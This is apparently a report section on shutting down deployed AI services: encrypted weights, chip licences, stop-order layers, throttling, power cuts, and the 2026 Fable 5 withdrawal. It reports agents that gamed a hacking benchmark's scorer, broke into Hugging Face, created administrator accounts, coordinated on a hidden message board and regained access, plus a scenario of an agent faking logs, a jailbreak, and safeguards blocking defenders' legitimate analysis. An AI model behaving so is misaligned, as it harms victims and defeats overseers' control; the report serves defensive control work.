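Encrypting the weights lets a company disable one model without affecting others on the same chips. The developer encrypts them before sending them to the serving sites, so the copy on a site's disks is useless without a key. When the control plane starts a replica, the machine sends a key server a signed report of its hardware and software. The key server checks the report, confirms that no stop order is in force, and sends the key in a form that only that machine can open. The machine then decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the data centre's administrators can't look into.

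Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that Nvidia already offers the protected area as Confidential Computing and that it can restrict a machine to approved code. They warn, however, that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government.

This arrangement would also keep the control plane from undoing a shutdown by replacing the replicas that engineers have stopped. Once the key server stops releasing the key, new replicas can't load the model.

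Withholding the key does not stop a replica that already has it. Suppose one replica in ten restarts on an average day because of faults, updates and changes in demand. A week after the key server stops releasing the key, 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the original replicas would still be running. To stop them sooner, the software in the protected area has to erase the key and the decrypted weights when it receives a stop order or its lease expires.

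The slow decline helps when the key server fails by accident. At the same rate, an hour's failure would affect fewer than one replica in 200, and most users wouldn't notice. A wider failure that restarted every replica at once would be much worse, because none could come back until the key server did. The key server should therefore not depend on the cloud whose machines it unlocks.

The scheme also fails if someone has an unencrypted copy of the weights. The developer needs to protect them during training and testing, when many employees and programs may have access. Barnett and colleagues judge that securing weights still takes significant work. They assign the lowest level of readiness to models that can run only on particular hardware and so would be useless to a thief without it. Scher and Thiergart suggest the less elegant precaution of using strong security to keep the weights inside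 one data centre and watching that building closely.

### Lost keys, refused licences and old chips

If all the chips depend on one signing key, anyone who destroys the key disables the chips permanently, and anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Splitting the power to sign among several key holders deals with both dangers. If any three of five holders can issue a licence together, the system can survive the loss of two keys, and a thief with two keys can't sign anything. Petrie also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only some of them.

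A break in communications could also stop the chips. Petrie proposes making each licence last for days and having satellite links, or even couriers with storage devices, ready to deliver new ones. Longer licences protect users but make a deliberate shutdown slower, as long leases do.

Abuse by the licensing authority is harder to prevent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "controllable pause button" that governments could use to halt dangerous AI development. A government could also use it against a rival country's industry or a company it disliked. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors".

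Petrie argues that chip makers should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest, and suggests that several regulators should sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. This makes it hard for one corrupt regulator to license a dangerous project, but protects much less against wrongful refusals. If six of nine regulators must sign, any four can switch the chips off by refusing. Requiring eight signatures would make a false licence harder to obtain, but would let any two regulators switch the chips off.

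Owners who fear such a refusal could save up licences in advance. To prevent this, Petrie would have regulators issue new licences only after the chips had proved that they had used the old ones. A fairer arrangement might let owners keep a few weeks' licences in reserve, so that they could challenge a refusal before their machines stopped. The reserve would also let a dangerous project run for those extra weeks, so regulators should probably not allow one for chips that run the most capable models.

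Licensing would also have to cover chips that companies have already bought. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware update could bring licensing to many of them within a year, and that the H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. A chip can permanently record the oldest firmware it will accept, which keeps its owner from going back to a version without licensing. But someone first has to persuade the owner to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. Another possibility is to attach a separate secure processor to each existing chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

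Newer chips will gradually outnumber the old ones. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. If the forecast is right, the chips in use in mid-2025 will provide only about a tenth of the total by mid-2027. They will still be able to run any model they could run in 2025.

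## What a stop order has to switch off in an AI service

A switch can disable a missile by disconnecting its igniter, but an AI service has no single part like that. User accounts, routers, agent programs, replicas, stored weights, cables and generators all help keep a model available, and several companies may control them. Lawmakers want AI "kill switches", but Frazier (2026) points out in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear what such a switch would shut off. A stop order has to specify which of these layers to stop as well as which model, because stopping one layer often leaves the others running.

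### From user accounts to electricity

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared for a stop and has already decided on one.

| Layer | Who can act | Time needed | What else stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access and credentials | Developer, and each cloud that resells the model | Seconds to minutes | Nothing, if the block covers one model | Loaded replicas |
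| Router | Developer or cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Little | Replicas, and programs that connect to them directly |
| Agent sessions and tools | Developer, customer, owners of the tools | Minutes to days | The customer's work in progress | The model, and anything the agent has started elsewhere |
| Replicas | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes | Answers in progress | Stored weights, and the control plane's target |
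| Stored weights | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes to withhold a key, days to delete every copy | Routine restarts of the model | Replicas that have already loaded the weights |
| Network links | Cloud provider, data-centre operator, telecoms companies | Minutes to hours | Every online service at the site | Computing inside the building |
| Power | Data-centre operator; a utility can cut only the grid supply | Minutes to hours | Everything in the hall | Weights on disk |

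Refusing requests is the quickest and most precise stop. A developer can remove one model from the list each account may use, and customers can keep using its other models. However, the model's replicas stay loaded, so an employee or an intruder on the internal network may still be able to use them. A stop like this seems to have happened by accident on 17 July 2026. According to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #5648* (2026), a fault kept users from selecting Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for an hour and eleven minutes. The cause was apparently an error in usage credits, which customers buy in advance, and the model may have been working normally.

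Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that major providers already sell the technical basis for fifteen. These methods work only if the deployer, the company that runs the model for users, cooperates. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

A block at the router covers every account at once, including any that the access lists missed. But a company's testing tools may connect to the replicas directly, and an answer already in progress may continue for minutes unless the router also closes open connections.

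Agents are harder to stop because the program directing an agent often runs on the customer's own computers. If the model stops answering, the program may try again later or switch to another company's model. Anything the agent has already set up, such as a scheduled job or a rented server, keeps running without it. Somebody therefore has to revoke the agent's credentials for each tool, and the model's developer usually doesn't control them.

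Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where someone could have stopped an agent but nobody did, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical means, not legal authority. The victim can sometimes stop an attack without knowing its source, as Hugging Face did with the July 2026 intrusion, which OpenAI traced to its own agents four days later. But blocking an agent at one victim doesn't stop the model behind it, which may then attack another.

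Ending the replicas stops the model's computation without affecting other models in the building. This is usually quick, because Kubernetes by default gives a program 30 seconds to finish its work before killing it. The weights remain on disk, so the control plane can load them again.

Deleting the weights is a poor way to stop a model quickly. Besides the master copy, there may be copies in each region, on individual machines, and in backups. Deletion has no effect on running replicas, and a single forgotten copy can be used to reload the model across a whole site. A one-terabyte model crosses a ten-gigabit link in about thirteen minutes. Withholding the key to encrypted weights is faster and easier to reverse.

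Cutting a site's network links isolates everything in the building, including other companies' services and possibly the receiver for stop orders. The replicas stay loaded and may continue any work they already have, unless the site needs a lease and it runs out.

### Software that undoes a stop

Reliability engineers design cloud services to keep working when some equipment fails. Unless engineers program the software to distinguish a deliberate stop from a failure, it works around both.

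Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested how data centres could help an overloaded electricity grid. They ran the same open model in Ashburn, Virginia, and in Chicago, on 80 Nvidia H100 chips in each place, and sent both a steady stream of simulated requests. Then they limited every chip in Ashburn to 375 watts, a little over half its normal maximum, reducing the power over 15 minutes and holding it there for three hours.

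The router detected that Ashburn had slowed and sent some of Ashburn's requests to Chicago. Waiting times in Chicago rose briefly, until an autoscaler, a program that matches capacity to demand, brought more chips into use. Chicago's power consumption rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first fragment of an answer.

This worked for the grid, but it would have failed as a way to stop the model, because the model did more work in Illinois as soon as it did less in Virginia. Nobody in Chicago had to approve the change or even know about it.

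The service restarts replicas as automatically as it reroutes requests. The control plane's target, which engineers call the "desired state", may be set in several places. Each region's control plane has its own target, which an autoscaler may keep adjusting, and the autoscaler may have a minimum of, say, ten replicas. Many companies also keep the official settings in a central file, and another program regularly compares that file with what is running and corrects any difference. If an engineer sets one region's target to zero but forgets the file, every replica there may soon be running again.

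A stop order therefore has to change the desired state first, starting with the central file, and suspend the autoscalers. It then has to block requests in every region. Engineers should end the replicas only after that, since ending them in one region while the routers still accept requests would push the work into the others. In an emergency, the company could send all these commands at once, as long as the change to the desired state doesn't wait for replicas to finish.

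The error code that a stopped service returns also matters. Many programs retry when they receive a 503, the standard web code for a service that is temporarily unavailable. Retries from millions of programs could overload the routers, and also the model when it comes back online. A 404, which means "not found", usually makes a program stop trying.

The Air Force duplicates the crews that command a Minuteman missile, while a cloud company duplicates the system to be commanded. Each silo has one missile, and any of five crews can command it. A cloud company may have hundreds of identical replicas, with one control plane in each region and one team of engineers on call.

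Duplicating control centres makes a stop more reliable, whereas duplicating serving sites makes it less reliable. An extra control centre gives an order another way to get through without adding any missiles. An extra serving site reduces outages for users but adds a place where the order can fail. If each site is out of action 1 per cent of the time, and the sites fail independently, a service with one site is down 1 per cent of the time and a service with three is down one-millionth of the time. But if each site also fails to carry out 1 per cent of stop orders, the chance that the model keeps running somewhere rises from 1 per cent with one site to about 3 per cent with three.

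A company can't solve this by having fewer sites, since users need them. It can add commanders, as the Air Force did, and it can make every replica depend on something people can take away. The simplest example is a shared record of which models may run, which every control plane has to check before starting a replica. Reliability engineers would normally try to remove such a single point of failure, and with good reason, since Google's June 2025 outage began in a program that checked requests in every region. But a stop needs a shared point like this, so the company should keep the check very simple and protect it better than almost anything else it runs.

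### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users worldwide within hours of a government order. The withdrawal is the best real test of a global stop so far, but it tested only the access layer.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, called administration officials about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*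 (2026).

Two accounts of Friday differ, though both could be true. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The 90 minutes would have ended at 2:30, and Fable was still available hours later.

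Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day. The export control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Axios attributed the letter to the White House, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

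On paper, the order required only a partial stop, but it became a worldwide one because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could already block users in hostile countries, but a user's location doesn't establish their nationality. A filter by country would have misclassified both a French engineer in Ohio and an American in Paris. Anthropic could therefore comply immediately only by cutting off everyone.

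The status notices show roughly how fast the shutdown went. Anthropic announced at 8:50 p.m. that it had suspended both models on its website and on the interface other companies' programs use, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 Amazon's cloud business posted that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable, roughly four hours and forty minutes after the order arrived.

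Anthropic probably spent much of that time talking. Axios reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other executives argued with the administration after learning that it would impose the controls. Once they had decided, the stop may have taken only minutes, but it depended partly on Amazon acting on Anthropic's request. Companies further down the chain learned of it later. Netlify, which hosts websites and resells access to AI models, posted at 4:25 the next morning that its customers' requests to Fable were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

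The stop left all of Anthropic's other models available. The weights of the stopped models survived, since Anthropic later brought the same models back. The company's statements do not show whether it shut down every replica or left some loaded and only blocked access to them. This hardly matters for an export rule, provided that nobody the rule covers can use the models. If the danger had come from the model itself, whether any replicas stayed loaded would have been the most important question.

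Anthropic disputed the reason for the order from the start. It later tested several weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same exploit code. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the report.

The return was slower than the withdrawal and came in stages:

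- On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms.
- The clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow as quickly as possible.

Fable was public for three days, then offline for more than eighteen. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early users. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* describes a programmer who tested Amazon's service after the official return and found that one of its interfaces still returned a message that the model "does not exist" in every region tried. A company that restarts a model through several clouds should expect leftover blocks like this.

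The first stage of the return also suggests how officials could have written a narrower order. Anthropic could restore access to Mythos for particular organisations because its systems can identify an organisation's account, but those systems had no record of each user's nationality. A partial stop order should therefore use categories the access system already checks, such as account, organisation, region or type of request. If a government expects to need another category, the company has to start collecting that information before the emergency.

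After the episode, Forrester's *Total Recall* advised companies to test fallback models in advance, use software that can reroute work between providers, and explore running models on their own machines "to avoid external control". This is sensible for a business that has just lost a supplier overnight, but if companies follow the advice, more agents will continue their tasks with a different model when someone stops the first. To stop a dangerous task, people will have to end the agent's session and cancel its credentials as well as stop the model.

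### Slowing a model down

Developers throttle their models every day by limiting how many requests each account can make in a minute and how many tokens it can use. A program that exceeds the limit gets an error, usually code 429, and has to wait. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would need usage credits. The aim was probably to ration chips or control costs, but a company could tighten the same limits in an emergency.

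Limiting each account's request rate can slow a dangerous agent even when reducing the number of replicas would not. If a fleet has 200 replicas that can each handle 50 requests at once, it has room for 10,000. On a quiet night when users are sending only 4,000, halving the fleet still leaves room for 5,000, so the agent and everyone else continue at full speed. Cutting each account to a quarter of its usual rate would make an agent's one-hour task take four hours, provided the agent was already working at the limit and could not spread the work over several accounts.

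Limiting a cluster's power is another way to throttle it. In London, Williams and colleagues tested a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips that was training models and processing batches of requests. After an unannounced signal based on a real grid emergency, the cluster's power use fell by about 30 per cent within 40 seconds. In other trials it fell by 40 per cent in about a minute. The control software slowed or paused low-priority jobs, while high-priority jobs kept nearly all their speed.

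That is the right choice for a shortage of electricity but could be the wrong one for a dangerous model. A stop order has to name the model, because a company would probably give its most popular model high priority, and a general order to use 40 per cent less power might then slow everything except the model that worried people.

A company can also remove some of a model's abilities and leave the rest. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity work. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. For most users, a classifier is far better than losing the model, but it protects only against dangers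 it can recognise.

Retirement is the most orderly way to withdraw a model. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after that. Retirement does not destroy the model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A developer that keeps the weights can run a retired model again, and so can anyone who steals them.

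### Cutting the power

Stopping one data centre can be simple. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, on a local cutoff: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thought that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a rogue AI confined to data centres, but doubt that anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

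*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Jeff Colgan at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what would happen if American officials tried to cut the power. It places this last in a sequence of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
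| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is itself compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Telecoms companies, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Officials miss one of the many connections, or lack suitable powers |
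| 6. Disconnect it from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

In a company's own service, shutting down the model would include disabling the router, the replicas and the key to the weights. The ladder is most useful where the developer can't do this. Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in rented space. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

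This is a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can locate, the kind of case where Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most wanted. They don't expect it to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. They also warn against treating the failure of several rungs as bad luck, because a capable system might cause those failures by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise stop it. The rungs could therefore fail together from a common cause, like the control centres in a squadron.

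Legal obstacles are the larger problem with ordering a power cut, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), but cutting the grid connection is also an unreliable way to shut down a data centre. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Batteries take over almost instantly when the supply fails, and diesel generators usually start within seconds. Many data centres store enough fuel for a day or more and can have more delivered by truck.

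Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a power line in Ashburn caused data centres to switch briefly to their backup generators, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). Early reports put the drop in demand at more than 3 gigawatts within seconds. Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) gives 3.8 gigawatts, the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of thirteen states. Most of the computers had only changed their source of electricity, although to the grid operator it looked as if a huge number had switched off.

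If a utility disconnected a data centre to stop a model, batteries and generators would probably keep the model running. People inside the building can disconnect these as well as the grid supply. If they refuse, officials have to cut the grid supply, prevent fuel deliveries and wait for the backup power to run out, and an agent could do a great deal in a day of waiting.

A sudden power cut at many sites would also endanger the grid. When a large load disappears, voltage and frequency rise until power stations reduce their output. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) points to a similar event in 2024, which had been investigated by NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability standards in North America. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals on large computing loads to the federal energy regulator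 in November 2026. PJM has been considering "ride-through" standards that would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances.

Fifty serving sites using 100 megawatts each would draw 5 gigawatts, more than the grid lost in July, though they would probably be spread over several grids. An operator that still controls its software should therefore shut down the replicas first, region by region if there is time, and cut the power only after consumption has fallen. An operator that has lost control of its software should warn the grid control rooms before opening the breakers, even if it can give only a few minutes' notice.

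## Why an AI service differs from a single-purpose weapon

A Minuteman missile stays where the Air Force put it, has one use, and does nothing until someone launches it. None of this is true of an AI service, so a company that copied the Minuteman command system exactly would get parts of its own system wrong. Most of the differences make an AI service harder to stop, but a few make mistakes easier to correct.

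### When doing nothing is dangerous

A missile crew that is unsure what to do can usually wait without anyone outside the control centre noticing, but a crew in an AI command centre has no neutral choice, because waiting lets any harm continue and shutting down the service interrupts every user.

Mistaken stops are also much easier to see than mistaken delays. A hospital that loses its AI service will complain within minutes. A well-judged stop may bring the same complaints, and managers will see no harm to weigh against them because the stop prevented it. Managers who judge crews by the complaints will teach them to delay stopping the service.

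An abrupt stop can itself cause damage. Perez compares AI agents to chemical plants, which hold material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Cutting the power can cause the leak or explosion the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. Escalators have a milder version of this problem. Those on Washington's metro had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps gently within 60 inches, and an emergency stop that worked at once and could injure riders.

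An AI company should have both a gentle stop and an immediate one. In a gentle stop, each site refuses new requests but lets its replicas finish the answers they have begun. Five minutes would be enough for almost every conversation, but not for an agent six hours into moving a company's records. The program that runs the agent should save the agent's progress after every step and list the completed changes, so that someone can finish the job or reverse it. The immediate stop is for cases when five more minutes would be too dangerous.

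One advantage of an always-running service over a missile is that its owner can practise shutting it down. An AI company can stop one site on a quiet night while its other sites take over the users, but the Air Force can't launch a missile from a working silo in Montana just to test the system. Regular shutdowns also reveal which customers have no alternative and give them a reason to arrange one.

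### Hospitals and hackers on the same machines

A missile silo has one function, whereas a single cluster of chips may be summarising a patient's notes, correcting a student's code and directing an agent that is breaking into someone's network. This variety is the main attraction of general-purpose AI, which *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines as systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. It also means that shutting down the cluster to stop the agent would interrupt the other two tasks.

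The company could give different users their own clusters. Hospitals might have one, ordinary subscribers another, and agents with access to the internet a third, so that a crew could stop the agents without cutting off the hospitals. But separate clusters can't share spare capacity. Suppose ten groups of users each need 100 replicas on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and their demand varies independently. To cover demand up to three standard deviations above the average, each group's cluster needs 130 replicas, or 1,300 in all. On a shared cluster, the standard deviation of total demand is √10 × 10, or about 32, so 1,095 replicas are enough. Separate clusters would therefore need about 19 per cent more chips. The real difference is probably smaller, because demand from different groups tends to rise and fall together during the day.

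Dedicated clusters help most when the danger comes from what some users are doing. If the model itself is dangerous, the hospitals' replicas are just as suspect, because they have the same weights. Even then, a model that can only summarise notes has fewer ways to do harm than one with command-line access, so a crew might reasonably stop it last.

A crew can also stop a single agent or customer account, but this works poorly if agents share what they learn. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were communicating through an improvised message board. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent worked out how to make Hugging Face's server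 share unrelated files, and within hours hundreds of others were using the method. Stopping the first agent at that point would have achieved very little. A selective stop should cover every agent that shares a workspace with the suspect agent, even if most of them have done nothing wrong.

Some users will need a fallback whatever the company does. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when AI fails, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. The fallback could be a different model or a procedure that doesn't use AI. A second copy of the same model wouldn't work, because a stop order would apply to it too.

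People defending themselves against an attack may need a fallback more urgently than anyone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff tried to analyse an intruder's activity with leading commercial models. Their requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and afterwards advised other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. A stop order could lock defenders out just as those safeguards did. Before stopping a model because its agents are attacking someone, a crew should find out whether the victims are using the same model to defend themselves.

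### Copies that no centre can reach

A Minuteman missile weighs more than 30 tonnes, and the Air Force knows where all 400 are, but anyone who can read a model's files can copy them. Barnett and colleagues warn that it becomes very hard to prevent the use of powerful weights once they reach the public or malicious people. The copies would also be hard to find. Colgan and colleagues point out that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

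An openly released model has no command centre. The developer of GLM-5.2 could not have switched off the copy on Hugging Face's machines. That was part of the copy's value in an emergency, but the developer could not switch off an attacker's copy either. The last dependable chance to stop such a model is before its release. Barnett and colleagues suggest restricting open releases of models with high-risk abilities and giving selected users controlled access instead. Chip licences might eventually stop some copies, but only those running on chips that need a licence.

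Even a company that does not share its model weights can lose track of them. After the July intrusion, OpenAI set out to shut down the experimental model mainly responsible and the rest of its family. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family had stopped. On 25 July, the company ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. But on 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) that had been missing from the earlier count. According to OpenAI's technical report, this checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why people overlooked it.

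A company therefore needs a register of every stored copy and running replica, including versions its researchers have modified. The register should record which model each version came from. A stop order that identified a model only by a digital fingerprint of its weights would miss every modified version, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

Shutting down a model can still be worthwhile if some copies keep running. Suppose a company runs 10,000 replicas and a thief who stole the weights has enough chips to run ten. Stopping the company's replicas removes 99.9 per cent of the model's capacity, which would greatly reduce a harm that depends on volume, such as mass fraud. It would do much less against a harm that takes only one successful run, such as designing a weapon. For models that could help design a weapon, protecting the weights matters more than the speed of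 a stop order.

### After the agent has stopped

A launched missile is harder to stop than a running AI service. An inhibit can hold the missile in its silo, but nobody can recall or disarm it after launch. According to Allen and Levin's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024), designers chose this deliberately because they feared an enemy could disable the missiles in flight by radio. Test missiles usually carried explosives that controllers could set off remotely if the missile went off course, but the Strategic Air Command refused to put them on operational missiles. One of its commanders, General Thomas Power, argued that they would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to try to destroy or disarm any nuclear weapon it launched by accident, but the United States has never fielded a way to do this.

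Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want the Air Force to add a one-way radio link to Sentinel. A missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, burning its engines for the first five and then coasting for another 20 to 25. An abort signal could reach it for most of that time, but not while hot gas surrounds the warhead during re-entry. Depending on when it arrived, the signal could destroy the rocket, divert it into space or disarm the warhead. A satellite link of 50 bits a second would be fast enough, since even a 768-bit signed order would take about 15 seconds to send.

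The case for the link depends on whether engineers can keep an enemy from using it. Allen and Levin think modern cryptography can prevent that. Power's objection is still partly valid, because one undiscovered flaw could disarm the whole missile force at once. An AI company has much less reason to leave out a means of recall, since a forged order to cancel an agent's work would seldom be catastrophic.

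An agent's effects can outlast it, much as a missile's flight outlasts the launch order. Stopping the agent doesn't withdraw its messages, refund its payments or restore the records it changed. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computing. People stop the agent, but the plants take days to recover, during which much of the population has no other source of drinking water.

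After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. The day before, agents running a different OpenAI model had found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. A shutdown therefore isn't complete until someone has removed what the agents left behind, because other agents can use it.

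Unlike the Air Force with a launched missile, a company can give itself time to cancel or undo most of what its agents do. Perez suggests requiring a delay before certain actions become final. A bank could hold an agent's transfer before settling it, a storage system could keep deleted files recoverable, and a mail server could hold outgoing messages. Important records should have a separate copy that the agent can't reach. Perez would delay only actions whose possible harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

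A delay helps only if it is longer than the time people need to notice a problem. If a bank holds an agent's payments for an hour and a crew stops the agent 40 minutes after its first fraudulent payment, the bank can cancel all the fraudulent payments, but if the fraud takes a week to discover, almost all the money will be gone. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a delay of a few hours would have been useless for an intrusion like that one.

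### Judging the evidence

A launch crew decides whether a message is genuine by checking that its codes match, and doesn't have to judge whether the country should go to war. A crew with the power to stop an AI model can't rely on checking codes, because it has to judge whether something is going wrong, often from incomplete logs and conflicting reports.

In July 2026 the people with the best evidence worked for a different company from the people who could stop the model. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which may be impossible to solve. The agents had found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical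 report.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders trace unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that they needn't stop it | |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken control of the software store that hosts the message board, and take it offline | |
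| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break into production systems |
| 16 July | | The company announces that it has dealt with an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads staff to connect the intrusion with OpenAI's own agents | The company confirms that the stolen credentials match |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

Hugging Face detected the intruder first, when its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security warnings, connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. The company ended the attack two days later, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI (2026) also credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out, and it reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according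 to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI could have stopped the model at any time but didn't know it should. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report that the two companies first communicated on 20 July, so the earlier enquiry may not have reached the people investigating. Within OpenAI, the responders on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board, but the leaders in charge of detecting incidents did not yet know about it or understand its importance.

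Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it may already have had a useful clue. A public list of such names, with a phone number that someone always answers, might have saved several days. An AI command centre should take reports from outsiders at any hour, and its crew should be able to look up which of the company's agents have contacted a victim's machines.

The crew also needs some idea of how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a stop would then prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping needlessly. Stopping is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

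*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and one of them is dangerous. A detector that catches it but also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions will raise about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one. If missing the dangerous session would do 10,000 times as much harm as needlessly pausing a harmless one, the crew should pause any session whose chance of being dangerous exceeds about one in 10,000. About one alarm in 1,000 is real, so a single alarm easily justifies a pause. But if needlessly stopping the whole model would do a tenth as much harm as the stop might prevent, the crew should wait until the chance of danger is about 9 per cent, which would require much more evidence than one alarm.

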